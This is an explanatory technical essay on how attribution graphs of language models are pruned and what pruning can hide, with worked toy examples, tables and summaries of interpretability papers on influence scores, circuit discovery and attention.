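Many nodes affect the output mainly through other nodes. If a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the word "Dallas" may affect the answer mainly through a feature for Texas. The score therefore has to count indirect paths as well as direct edges.

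In a small invented graph, three features contribute directly to the output "Austin": "Texas" contributes 5, "say a capital" 3 and "say Dallas" −2. The negative contribution makes "Austin" less likely. The token *Dallas* contributes 4 to "Texas" and is the only input to "say Dallas". The token *capital* contributes 1 to "Texas" and is the only input to "say a capital".

The program first drops the minus signs, so a feature that works against the answer counts as much as one that supports it. It then divides each edge's weight by the total weight of all edges into the same node, so every node's inputs add up to 1. "Austin" gets 0.5 from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.2 from "say Dallas". "Texas" gets 0.8 from *Dallas* and 0.2 from *capital*.

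The strength of a path is the product of the numbers along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. *Dallas* has a path of strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through "Texas" and one of strength 0.2 through "say Dallas", so its influence is 0.6. The last column of the table shows the cumulative share of total influence, counting from the top row down.

| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Cumulative share |
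|---|---|---|
| *Dallas* (token) | 0.6 | 30% |
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 55% |
| *capital* (token) | 0.4 | 75% |
| "say a capital" | 0.3 | 90% |
| "say Dallas" | 0.2 | 100% |

A real graph has too many paths to list, so the program uses a matrix, A, with a row for each target node, a column for each source node, and the normalised edges as entries. Multiplying A by itself gives A², which holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes. A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The sum of all these is the influence matrix:

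B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends because the edges never form a loop, so no path is endless. The expression on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion.

Most graphs have several candidate outputs, and the program weights a node's influence on each output by that output's probability. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the method that includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. On a prompt about Dallas, the small model Gemma 2 gave "Austin" a probability of 44% and "not" about 8%. A node that contributes only to "not" therefore scores less than a fifth as high as one that contributes only to "Austin" by the same amount.

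Influence measures how much a node is involved in producing the output, regardless of whether it helps. If two paths from the same node have equal and opposite effects, they cancel out in the model's calculation, but the score adds their magnitudes. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, which would give "say Dallas" no influence. In their tests, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than simpler measures did.

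### Removing nodes, then edges

With the usual threshold of 0.8, the program goes down the ranked list of nodes until it has about 80% of the total influence. The exact stopping rule matters in the small example. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes only while the cumulative share is at or below the threshold, so it would stop at *capital*, with 75%, and remove "say a capital", leaving "Texas" as the only route to the answer. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a viewer for these graphs, gives a different rule in its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. There, the program keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, which would include "say a capital". In a graph with thousands of nodes, a difference of one node near the cutoff rarely matters.

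Influence counts the same path more than once, so the 80% isn't a share of the answer. The path from *Dallas* through "Texas" adds to the scores of both nodes, and the five scores add up to 2, not 1. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to the share of influence that pruning preserves.

After removing nodes, the program renormalises the remaining inputs and recalculates the influence scores. Suppose it has removed only "say Dallas". "Austin" now gets 0.625 of its input from "Texas" and 0.375 from "say a capital". An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. The output's influence is set to its probability, here 1. The edge from *Dallas* to "Texas" scores 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the edge from *capital* to "Texas" scores 0.125. An edge can score low either because it supplies a small part of its target's input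 or because the target has little influence.

The usual threshold for edges is 0.98, which keeps all five edges in this example. A threshold of 0.9 would remove the edge from *capital* to "Texas".

On real graphs, the two steps typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, though the figures depend on the length of the prompt. Removing nodes probably accounts for most of the reduction in edges. If nine nodes in ten are removed, only about one pair of nodes in a hundred remains, and the edge threshold then has to remove only four in five of the remaining edges. A pruned graph is still hard to read, since it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

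### The cost of a smaller graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. For each node, they calculate the share of its input that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes, which stand for whatever the features do not reproduce. They then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. After pruning, input from removed nodes also counts as unexplained.

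In the small example, removing "say Dallas" leaves 80% of the input to "Austin" explained, along with all of the input to the other two features. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, completeness is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3)/1.8, or about 0.89.

The table shows how four node thresholds affect the graph for one real prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
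|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. This is expected when a program removes the least influential nodes first. No setting in the table is obviously best, and a reader willing to read 137 nodes could reasonably prefer 0.9 to the default.

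Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret. The default thresholds therefore partly reflect how much a person can read, which is unrelated to how many features the model needed.

Completeness also gives partial credit. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. For one prompt about a telephone patent, features that can contribute to all later layers had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Features that each reproduce part of a single layer's output had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Single-layer features generally produce longer paths, and an error can enter at each extra step. If a fifth of the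 input is unexplained at each step, about 64% of the influence along two-step paths is fully explained, but only 41% along four-step paths.

Both scores measure how much of the simplified stand-in model's calculation passes through the nodes on the screen, and neither compares the graph with the original model.

A program can also produce smaller graphs by using features that are active less often. In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report tests that combined different levels of sparsity in training with different pruning thresholds. For a graph of a given size, using both methods gave better replacement scores than relying entirely on either one. They advise training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest, so someone who wants 20 features per token would start with 100 to 200.

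### One threshold, different sizes

A cumulative threshold keeps more nodes when influence is spread evenly, as the airport example showed for edges. *DifFRACT* provides a real example from an image-generating model that processes the image and the text prompt in two parallel streams. Each graph explains the activity of one target feature in one of the streams. The program first merges copies of the same feature at different positions, then applies thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The table gives the median graph sizes for 51 image targets and 35 text targets.

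| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, image targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reduction | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

The text graphs start out smaller than the image graphs but end up with more than one and a half times as many nodes and nearly four times as many edges. According to *DifFRACT*, a small group of image features holds much of the influence, so the program reaches 80% of it sooner than it does with text features, where influence is more evenly spread.

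The smaller image graphs also explain less. On average, features in the pruned graphs account for 84% of the input to a text target but only 46% of the input to an image target. Error nodes account for less than 4% more for text targets and another 30% for image targets. The program ranks only features and inputs, and keeps all error nodes. Its 80% setting is therefore a share of only the influence it ranks, so two graphs with the same setting can differ greatly in how much they explain.

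*DifFRACT* applies the 80% threshold to each stream separately. Image features dominate the deeper layers and text features the early ones, so a single ranking could remove a whole part of the model that contributed to the result. The disparity filter serves a similar purpose by comparing each edge with others at the same node. Either method, however, may keep items that would rank low in the whole graph.

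### Building only the most influential part

Pruning a complete graph wastes a lot of computation, because the program must first calculate the edges into thousands of nodes that it then removes. Each node requires a separate backward pass, a calculation that works from the node back towards the prompt. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use an adaptive method that builds only part of the graph.

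The program starts from the candidate outputs and calculates the edges into them. It then estimates the influence of every node it has found, calculates the edges into the most influential ones, and updates its estimates. It repeats this until it has explored a set number of nodes. Any node it has found but not explored counts as an error.

Van Ham and Perer's program for court rulings grows a graph in much the same way, always adding the best available candidate. But it can miss a valuable node that can be reached only through a low-value one. This can't happen in an attribution graph, because a node whose only edge leads to a weak feature gets just a share of that feature's influence.

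The program can still underestimate a token whose influence is spread across many small paths. Suppose ten features each supply 5% of the input to the output, and a single token supplies all the input to each feature. The token's influence is 0.5, but a program that has explored only two of the features would estimate it at 0.1. It would correct the estimate only by exploring the other eight, and because each looks unimportant, it may run out of budget before it reaches them.

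The budget also affects how much is left after pruning. *DifFRACT* normally explores up to 1,000 nodes, in batches of 50, which takes about 40 minutes per graph on a powerful processor. In a test on 30 targets, tripling the budget from 500 to 1,500 nodes raised the average size of the pruned graph from 317 nodes to 652 at the same 80% threshold. The correlation between predicted influence and the measured effects of ablation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. A reader therefore needs to know both the budget and the threshold to interpret a graph's size.

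The documentation for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, along with the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98. With about a hundred active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that limit, so the limit affects prompts as short as a long paragraph.

### What a reader can adjust

Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, released an open-source version in 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a library for generating the graphs and a viewer on Neuronpedia, where anyone can type in a prompt and get a graph without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review.

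As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the viewer has four panes. One shows the whole pruned graph. Clicking a node there fills a second pane with the nodes that contribute most to it and those it affects most. A third pane shows texts on which the node's feature is most active and the tokens the feature makes more or less likely, so the reader can interpret and label it. Control-clicking a node pins it to the fourth pane, which shows only the pinned nodes and the edges between them.

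The reader can also adjust how much of the graph to display. Neuronpedia's file format stores an influence value for each node, so the viewer can filter the graph without recalculating anything, like the dynamic queries of the 1990s. But this control can't restore nodes that were left out when the file was created, such as those below a threshold of 0.8. To see them, the reader has to generate the graph again with different settings, which Neuronpedia also allows.

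Readers may not notice that two graphs use different pruning thresholds. Hanna and colleagues published two example graphs whose web addresses contain thresholds of 0.6 for the Dallas prompt and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, both lower than the usual default. The addresses also record which nodes the researchers pinned and how they grouped them, so others can check the selection, but not what the researchers looked at and rejected.

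Neuronpedia has since added a way to strengthen or suppress a node in the viewer and see how the model's output changes, which it demonstrates with two steps of a reasoning process. It has also added graphs for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, that include an additional type of node for attention, described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. The file format for these graphs can list nodes that helped direct attention even if pruning removed them from the main graph, so the viewer can include such a node in the list of connections without drawing it.

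### Grouping features by hand

Even 55 nodes are a lot to explain, so researchers usually combine similar features into groups called supernodes. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features contribute to the same later nodes.

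Researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. Ideally, the features in a group support each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. Some choices require judgement, such as including in the Michael Jordan group a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, because it has a relevant role in this prompt.

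The final diagram is usually much smaller than the pruned graph. The Dallas graph from Hanna and colleagues has 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them in five groups, including a Texas group of six features. Ameisen and colleagues don't calculate completeness for such hand-picked diagrams because they often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". The completeness scores in the table above therefore apply to the pruned graph, not the simplified diagram.

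Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all the groups they needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, have since automated the grouping, using the model's own neurons instead of trained features. They calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. They compare neurons on both measures and combine the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average gives 0.5.

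This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard grouping method. The researchers still have to use judgement to choose the number of groups.

### Other ways to prune

Arora and colleagues also use a different pruning rule, which keeps every neuron that contributes more than 0.5% of the target, the sum of the model's raw scores for its five most likely next tokens. When influence is spread thinly over many neurons, a cumulative threshold keeps more of them, whereas this rule keeps fewer. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.1%, a cumulative threshold of 80% keeps 800 of them, and the 0.5% rule keeps none. If one neuron contributes 90% and ten others contribute 1% each, the same cumulative threshold keeps only the largest,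 and the 0.5% rule keeps all 11.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to study language models' mistakes on realistic tasks, some with prompts of more than 12,000 tokens. Each graph traces what contributes to the difference between the model's raw scores for a wrong token and a better alternative. Anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels out, which removes part of the graph. To keep the rest manageable, each node represents the model's entire internal state at one token and layer rather than a single feature.

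They then prune the edges between each pair of layers separately. One option is to remove edges below a fixed value, which they recommend when the values are comparable across layers. The other is to keep enough edges to make up a set share of each pair's total value, so that a pair doesn't lose all its edges just because their values are small.

Pruning layer by layer can cut a path in the middle. For example, it might keep the edge from *Dallas* to "Texas" but remove the edge from "Texas" to the output. Tan and colleagues therefore finish by removing every node that no longer has a path to the output. Every remaining node then connects to the answer, which makes the graph easier to follow. But this step also removes the loose fragments that would have shown that pruning had cut a path.

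Researchers faced the same choices before attribution graphs, when they looked for circuits made of larger parts of a model. Early work was mostly manual. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated it with ACDC, which works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the information passing along the edge with information from a different prompt, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. Each test requires running the model again, which is too slow for very large graphs. Edge attribution patching is much faster but approximate. It estimates the effects of all these replacements at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

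With these scores, a program typically builds the circuit greedily, starting from the output and adding the highest-scoring edges that lead to parts it has already included. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied whether a better selection method would produce more faithful circuits. Edges with negative scores make the model worse at the task, and ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores can let too many of them into the circuit. The researchers therefore reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

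They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the set of connected edges with the highest total score for a given circuit size. Together, the two changes brought circuits closer to the original model's behaviour in four of six final tests and made them slightly worse in the other two.

| Method | What it ranks | What it keeps | If influence is spread more evenly |
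|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Nodes, then edges | The top items up to a share of total influence | The graph grows |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons | Every neuron above 0.5% of the target | The graph may shrink to nothing |
| Tan and colleagues, fixed value | Edges | Every edge above the value, if it leads to the output | The graph may shrink to nothing |
| Tan and colleagues, share per pair of layers | Edges | The top edges for each pair of layers, if they lead to the output | The graph grows |
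| Nikankin and colleagues | Edges | A set number of edges | The size stays the same |

The new search was much better than the greedy one at finding edges with a high total score, but this made the circuits only slightly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suggest this is because the scores don't accurately reflect how much each edge affects the model's output. If so, there is a limit to how much a better threshold or search method can improve a circuit.

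## What can pruning hide in a circuit graph?

A cumulative threshold can leave a misleading graph even when every influence score is exact. Suppose two early features, A and B, feed three later ones, C, D and E. C gets all its input from A, D gets half from A and half from B, and E gets all its input from B. The output gets 60% of its input from C, 30% from D and 10% from E. A then has an influence of 0.75 (0.6 through C and 0.15 through D), and B has an influence of 0.25 (0.15 through D and 0.1 through E).

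| Feature | Influence | Cumulative share | Loss to the output if removed, when D needs both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 67.5% | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 82.5% | 0.3 |
| B | 0.25 | 95% | 0.4 |
| E | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rule in the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps only A and C. At 0.85 it also keeps D, but not B. The program then renormalises D's inputs, so A seems to supply all of them when it really supplies half. If A stands for Texas, B for capitals and D for "capital of Texas", then D seems to depend only on the state. Neuronpedia's slightly looser rule produces this second graph at the usual setting of 0.80.

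Testing the graph wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppressing A weakens D, as the graph predicts, and a reader who can't see B has no reason to suppress it. The completeness score counts D's missing input as unexplained, but it is a single number for the whole graph, so it doesn't show that the gap is at D.

D may switch off completely when it loses half of its input, as in the last column of the table. Removing B would then reduce the output by 0.4, with 0.3 from D and 0.1 from E. That is more than the loss from removing D itself, yet pruning removes B first because its influence score is lower.

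### Weak parts that work together

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", where the answer is "Ryan". It does this partly with attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads copy a name to the output, and others, called S-inhibition heads, keep those heads from copying the subject of the sentence, Dylan.

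The S-inhibition heads matter because of their effect on other heads, but edge attribution patching, the fast gradient-based method, gives them low scores. When Gu and colleagues used it to remove about 94% of the edges, some of these heads disappeared from the circuit. They preserved the heads by using the fast method only for a lenient first cut, then pruning further with a slower method that learns which set of edges to keep.

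The fast method reached an accuracy of 0.70 in 4 seconds, measured against a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. The slow method reached 0.77 in 49 minutes, and the combination reached 0.76 in 26 minutes. This evidence comes from one task and one small model, and the score differs from the influence score used for attribution graphs. But both scores are used to rank items one by one, so both can undervalue a part whose effect depends on another.

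In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for such parts among the same type of features that Ameisen and colleagues use. They kept a fixed number of features per prompt and examined those just below the cutoff. To test whether two features work together, they measured how much of the model's normal behaviour the pair restores and subtracted what each restores alone. A positive result means that the pair restores more than the two separate amounts added together.

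One feature that had narrowly missed the cutoff responds to tokens beginning with J. It scored +0.156 with a later feature for given names, apparently because an initial J makes the model more likely to treat "Jacob" as a name. It scored −0.375 with a feature specific to "Jacob", which suggests the two carry much of the same information.

Giving extra credit for cooperation improved small circuits a little. With 50 features per prompt on the name task, it reduced the average difference between the circuit's output and the Llama model's from 1.33 to 1.22 (0 means identical). Using 75 features without the extra credit gave the same result. With 200 features, the extra credit gave no advantage, since the circuit included most of the useful features near the 50-feature cutoff anyway. The output difference also varied across prompts by much more than this improvement, with a standard deviation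 of about 0.6.

Pruning can also remove backups, which are parts that do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three types of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share.

In the usual test, ACDC and similar methods replace the information on one edge at a time. This finds both inputs of an AND gate, because losing either one changes the gate's output. If an OR gate has two inputs, replacing the first changes nothing, so the program deletes it. Replacing the second then changes the output, so the program keeps it. The remaining circuit has one route where the model has two, and the order of testing determines which one is kept. Methods that estimate all the effects at once may miss both inputs.

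The reverse test starts from a run on a different prompt and restores the normal information one edge at a time. It finds the inputs of OR gates but has trouble with AND gates, so Chen, Yang and colleagues combined the two tests. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, they compared the circuits found by the combined test with circuits found by the usual test that had the same number of edges. Deleting the combined test's circuit from the model did noticeably more damage, which suggests that it contained more of the backups. Yet both types of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well when run on their own, so a score based on the output wouldn't have revealed the missing routes.

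Influence scores handle a backup route better when it is active alongside the main one. If two features each supply half of a later feature's input, both get credit, even if either would be enough alone. But a backup that becomes active only when the main route fails isn't in the attribution graph.

### Broken chains

Pruning can also remove the middle of a route while keeping both ends. Suppose an early feature X is the only input to ten later features, each of which supplies 4% of the output's input. The other 60% comes from a feature Y, whose only input is Z. X has an influence of 0.4, Y and Z have 0.6 each, and the ten features have 0.04 each. X, Y and Z together hold 80% of the total influence, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps these three and removes the ten features. X is then an isolated dot, although 40% of the output's input comes from it. The final clean-up that Tan and colleagues use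 would remove X too, leaving only the route from Z through Y to the output.

Chains of single-layer features have more places to break, because the same information often passes through a series of similar features that keep amplifying it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. If one is missing, a reader can't trace the path back any further. When the researchers used features that contribute directly to all later layers, the series shrank to features in the first layer. For a prompt of this kind, the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

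However, shorter paths can hide interactions between features. In the graph with single-layer features, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The shorter graph doesn't show this. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph is less accurate, though easier to read.

### Many small contributions

Sometimes a large part of the output depends on thousands of edges, none of which would stand out in a ranking. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's computation is needed to reproduce its predictions, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. The nodes in their graphs are the model's internal states at each token and layer, rather than features, and the edges are the operations that change those states. For a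 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has a graph of about 5 million edges.

Their method, s-Trace, starts at the output and repeatedly adds the strongest available edge, measured by its share of everything that flows into the same node, until the graph reaches a set size. The researchers then ran the model with all other edges switched off, at 26 sizes from 0.001% to 80% of the edges.

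About 0.1% of the edges, or 5,000 in a graph of 5 million, were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1%, or 50,000, recovered the most likely tokens that together made up 40% to 60% of the probability. Recovering more of the probability took roughly ten times as many edges, or several hundred thousand. A small graph can therefore recover the most likely token while leaving out most of what determines the probabilities of the alternatives.

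At 0.1%, about 80% of the edges were in the early and early-middle layers, and many of the same components appeared for every text. Beyond 1%, more of the added edges came from later layers and from attention. A strict size limit therefore underrepresents the later layers and attention. The models also tended to need more edges when they were uncertain or when the predicted word was rare, though these correlations were modest, so a graph of fixed size covers less for some prompts than for others.

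These percentages don't transfer directly to attribution graphs, which have different nodes and edges. The method also ranks edges by size without testing their effects, so a better method might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. Switching off edges completely can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results when they switched off attention in a gentler way, but they didn't try replacing edges with their average values.

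Results for features are broadly similar. In experiments by Chen, He and Mesgarani, 50 features per prompt recovered about 30% of Llama's preference for the correct name, and 200 recovered 43%. For Gemma 2, the figures were 34% and 55%. The choice of features matters a great deal, since it took about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the best 100.

### Is influence a good guide to importance?

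Pruning by influence does little harm if the features it removes have little effect on the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output. Influence predicted these changes best, followed by a feature's direct edge to the output and then its level of activity.

They also switched off individual features and compared the change in each later feature's activity with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. In plots for three of the prompts, few pairs of features combined low influence with a large measured effect. This matters most for pruning, which could wrongly remove such pairs because of their low scores.

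But some of this agreement is almost inevitable. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in the experiment, as the graph does, so a feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match its edge. The real test is whether an effect spreads as predicted, for example from A to B and then to C. Their method, constrained patching, tests this only partly because it sets the output of several layers to values calculated in advance, which blocks some or all of the indirect effects within those layers. For the correlation of 0.72, they used a range from the feature's own layer to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary.

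Predictions also get worse with distance. In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of making the same change to the original model and to its simplified stand-in. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Errors accumulated over further layers, and they were worse for the size of the effects than for their direction. A graph may therefore show correctly that an early feature promotes an answer but show the wrong strength. Since the pruning threshold depends on strength, this error may determine whether the feature is kept or removed.

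Ablation is an imperfect standard too. Chen, He and Mesgarani found that switching off a single feature often had no effect, because other features carried the same information or compensated for the loss. On average, only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma 2 and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect. Ranking features by this test worked reasonably well for a circuit of 50 features, but beyond about 200 the ranking was essentially random. If a feature has high influence but no ablation effect, its influence score may be wrong, or the model may have used it together with another feature that would have been enough alone.

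In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually test features in groups, which avoids some of this. They often have to push the features to negative values because setting them to zero doesn't change the answer enough, and they generally report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. These tests are good evidence that a group affects the answer in the expected direction, but weak evidence of how much it normally contributes.

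### What was never in the graph

Loosening the pruning threshold can restore only what the full graph contains. The full graph's most important omission is why the model moves information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show that the model chose that word because it followed "Aunt" before. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

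This gap can also distort the ranking used for pruning. In the graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had a very low influence score. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly directed attention, which the score doesn't measure. Pruning can therefore remove a node that matters mainly through its effect on attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. An attention head gives each position a score that determines how much information the head takes from that position. The researchers split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives the information and one at the position that supplies it. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features at "Sally" that mark the name of an aunt or uncle were important. When the researchers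 removed these features from the calculation in selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts.

They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads took over when some stopped attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. Here too, testing one part at a time would have understated each part's importance.

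This method also requires researchers to choose what to examine. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for those positions, and researchers again look mainly at the largest. The method doesn't automatically find the features that kept the head from attending elsewhere. To track which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues also switched to a different type of feature, which makes the steps between attention layers harder to interpret.

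Later work, such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still treats attention as fixed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes the lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token and proposes another way to analyse attention.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though their inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about someone it has little information on, a researcher needs to know why these features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when a researcher already has a suitable comparison in mind. Adding every inactive feature to the graph isn't practical, because there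 are tens of millions.

The third gap is the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Error nodes represent this remainder, but they have no inputs, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one. In one example, the model refused a garbled request for malware. Almost all the nodes at the misspelled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. Error nodes do make this gap visible, whereas nothing in the graph marks a missing reason for attention or an inactive feature.

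### What researchers leave out by hand

The simplified diagrams that researchers draw from a pruned graph leave out still more, including parts the model needs but Ameisen and colleagues consider "boring". For the multiple-choice question, for instance, they left out a direct route from the letter B and another route through a feature that promotes saying "B".

Whether a feature is boring depends on the question. Someone studying how the model combines digits can reasonably leave out the features that recognise a maths problem. But the smaller of the two models Ameisen and colleagues tested did much better at addition when the prompt began with "calc:", and someone asking why might need those features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and leaving out what they all share, which would make the choice more consistent but might remove the same features.

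The experiments show that suppressing the groups in a diagram has roughly the expected effects. This is evidence for the parts shown, but it doesn't reveal how much is missing, and the experiments didn't measure whether the parts in these diagrams would be sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Researchers can measure, at least approximately, how much a simplified graph leaves out. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a program that uses a cumulative threshold to reduce a graph of 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700, then groups the remaining features automatically. It calculates completeness and replacement scores by counting only the features in the groups. If published diagrams came with such scores, readers could see how much of the graph's influence the researchers had left out by hand. A score based on the model's answers would need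 more caution, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that some pruned graphs do better on a task than the model they are meant to explain.

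## Can pruning show a mechanism that the model does not rely on?

A pruned graph can misrepresent an output even when every edge it shows is accurate, because pruning can remove contributions that partly cancel the ones it keeps. Suppose one input adds 10 to a node and 25 others subtract 0.32 each. The small inputs subtract 8 in total, so the true sum is 2. The influence score ignores signs, so its total is 18. A cumulative threshold of 80% keeps inputs totaling up to 14.4 on that score, which covers the large input and 13 of the small ones. With their signs restored, these 14 inputs add up to 5.84, nearly three times the true sum.

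| Share of total weight allowed | Small inputs kept | Sum of visible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 9.36 |
| 80% | 13 | 5.84 |
| 95% | 22 | 2.96 |
| 98% | 23 | 2.64 |
| 100% | 25 | 2 |

If the node is the model's raw score for one answer and a rival answer scores 4, the model prefers the rival, but the visible inputs suggest the opposite. An ablation would confirm that the large input matters, since removing it lowers the sum from 2 to −8, but it wouldn't reveal the 12 missing inputs. The completeness score would also give little warning, because the visible inputs make up 79% of the total weight.

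The error reverses if a few strong inputs oppose the answer and many weak ones support it. A graph viewer could expose both errors by showing each node's total input next to the sum of its visible edges.

Real circuits also contain parts that work against the correct answer. In the task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, some attention heads lower that name's score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that its program, ACDC, missed these heads when it measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. Removing such a head widens this gap, so ACDC removed it. When ACDC measured changes in the model's whole output instead, it found the heads only at very low thresholds.

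### Splitting up a model's weights

The most direct experiments on this problem are in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Many of these parameters form matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another.

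The nodes in their graphs are pieces of these matrices, called parameter subcomponents, rather than features. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in its input and adds another pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly the first is present. The subcomponents of a matrix, plus a small remainder, add up to the matrix itself. Researchers can therefore switch some of them off and run a reduced version of the model, without building a stand-in. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token.

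To explain one prediction, the method starts with the subcomponents in use on that prompt and gives each an importance between 0 and 1. A program then adjusts these values over thousands of steps to keep the probability of the chosen word high with as few important subcomponents as possible. Subcomponents whose importance ends up at zero drop out of the graph.

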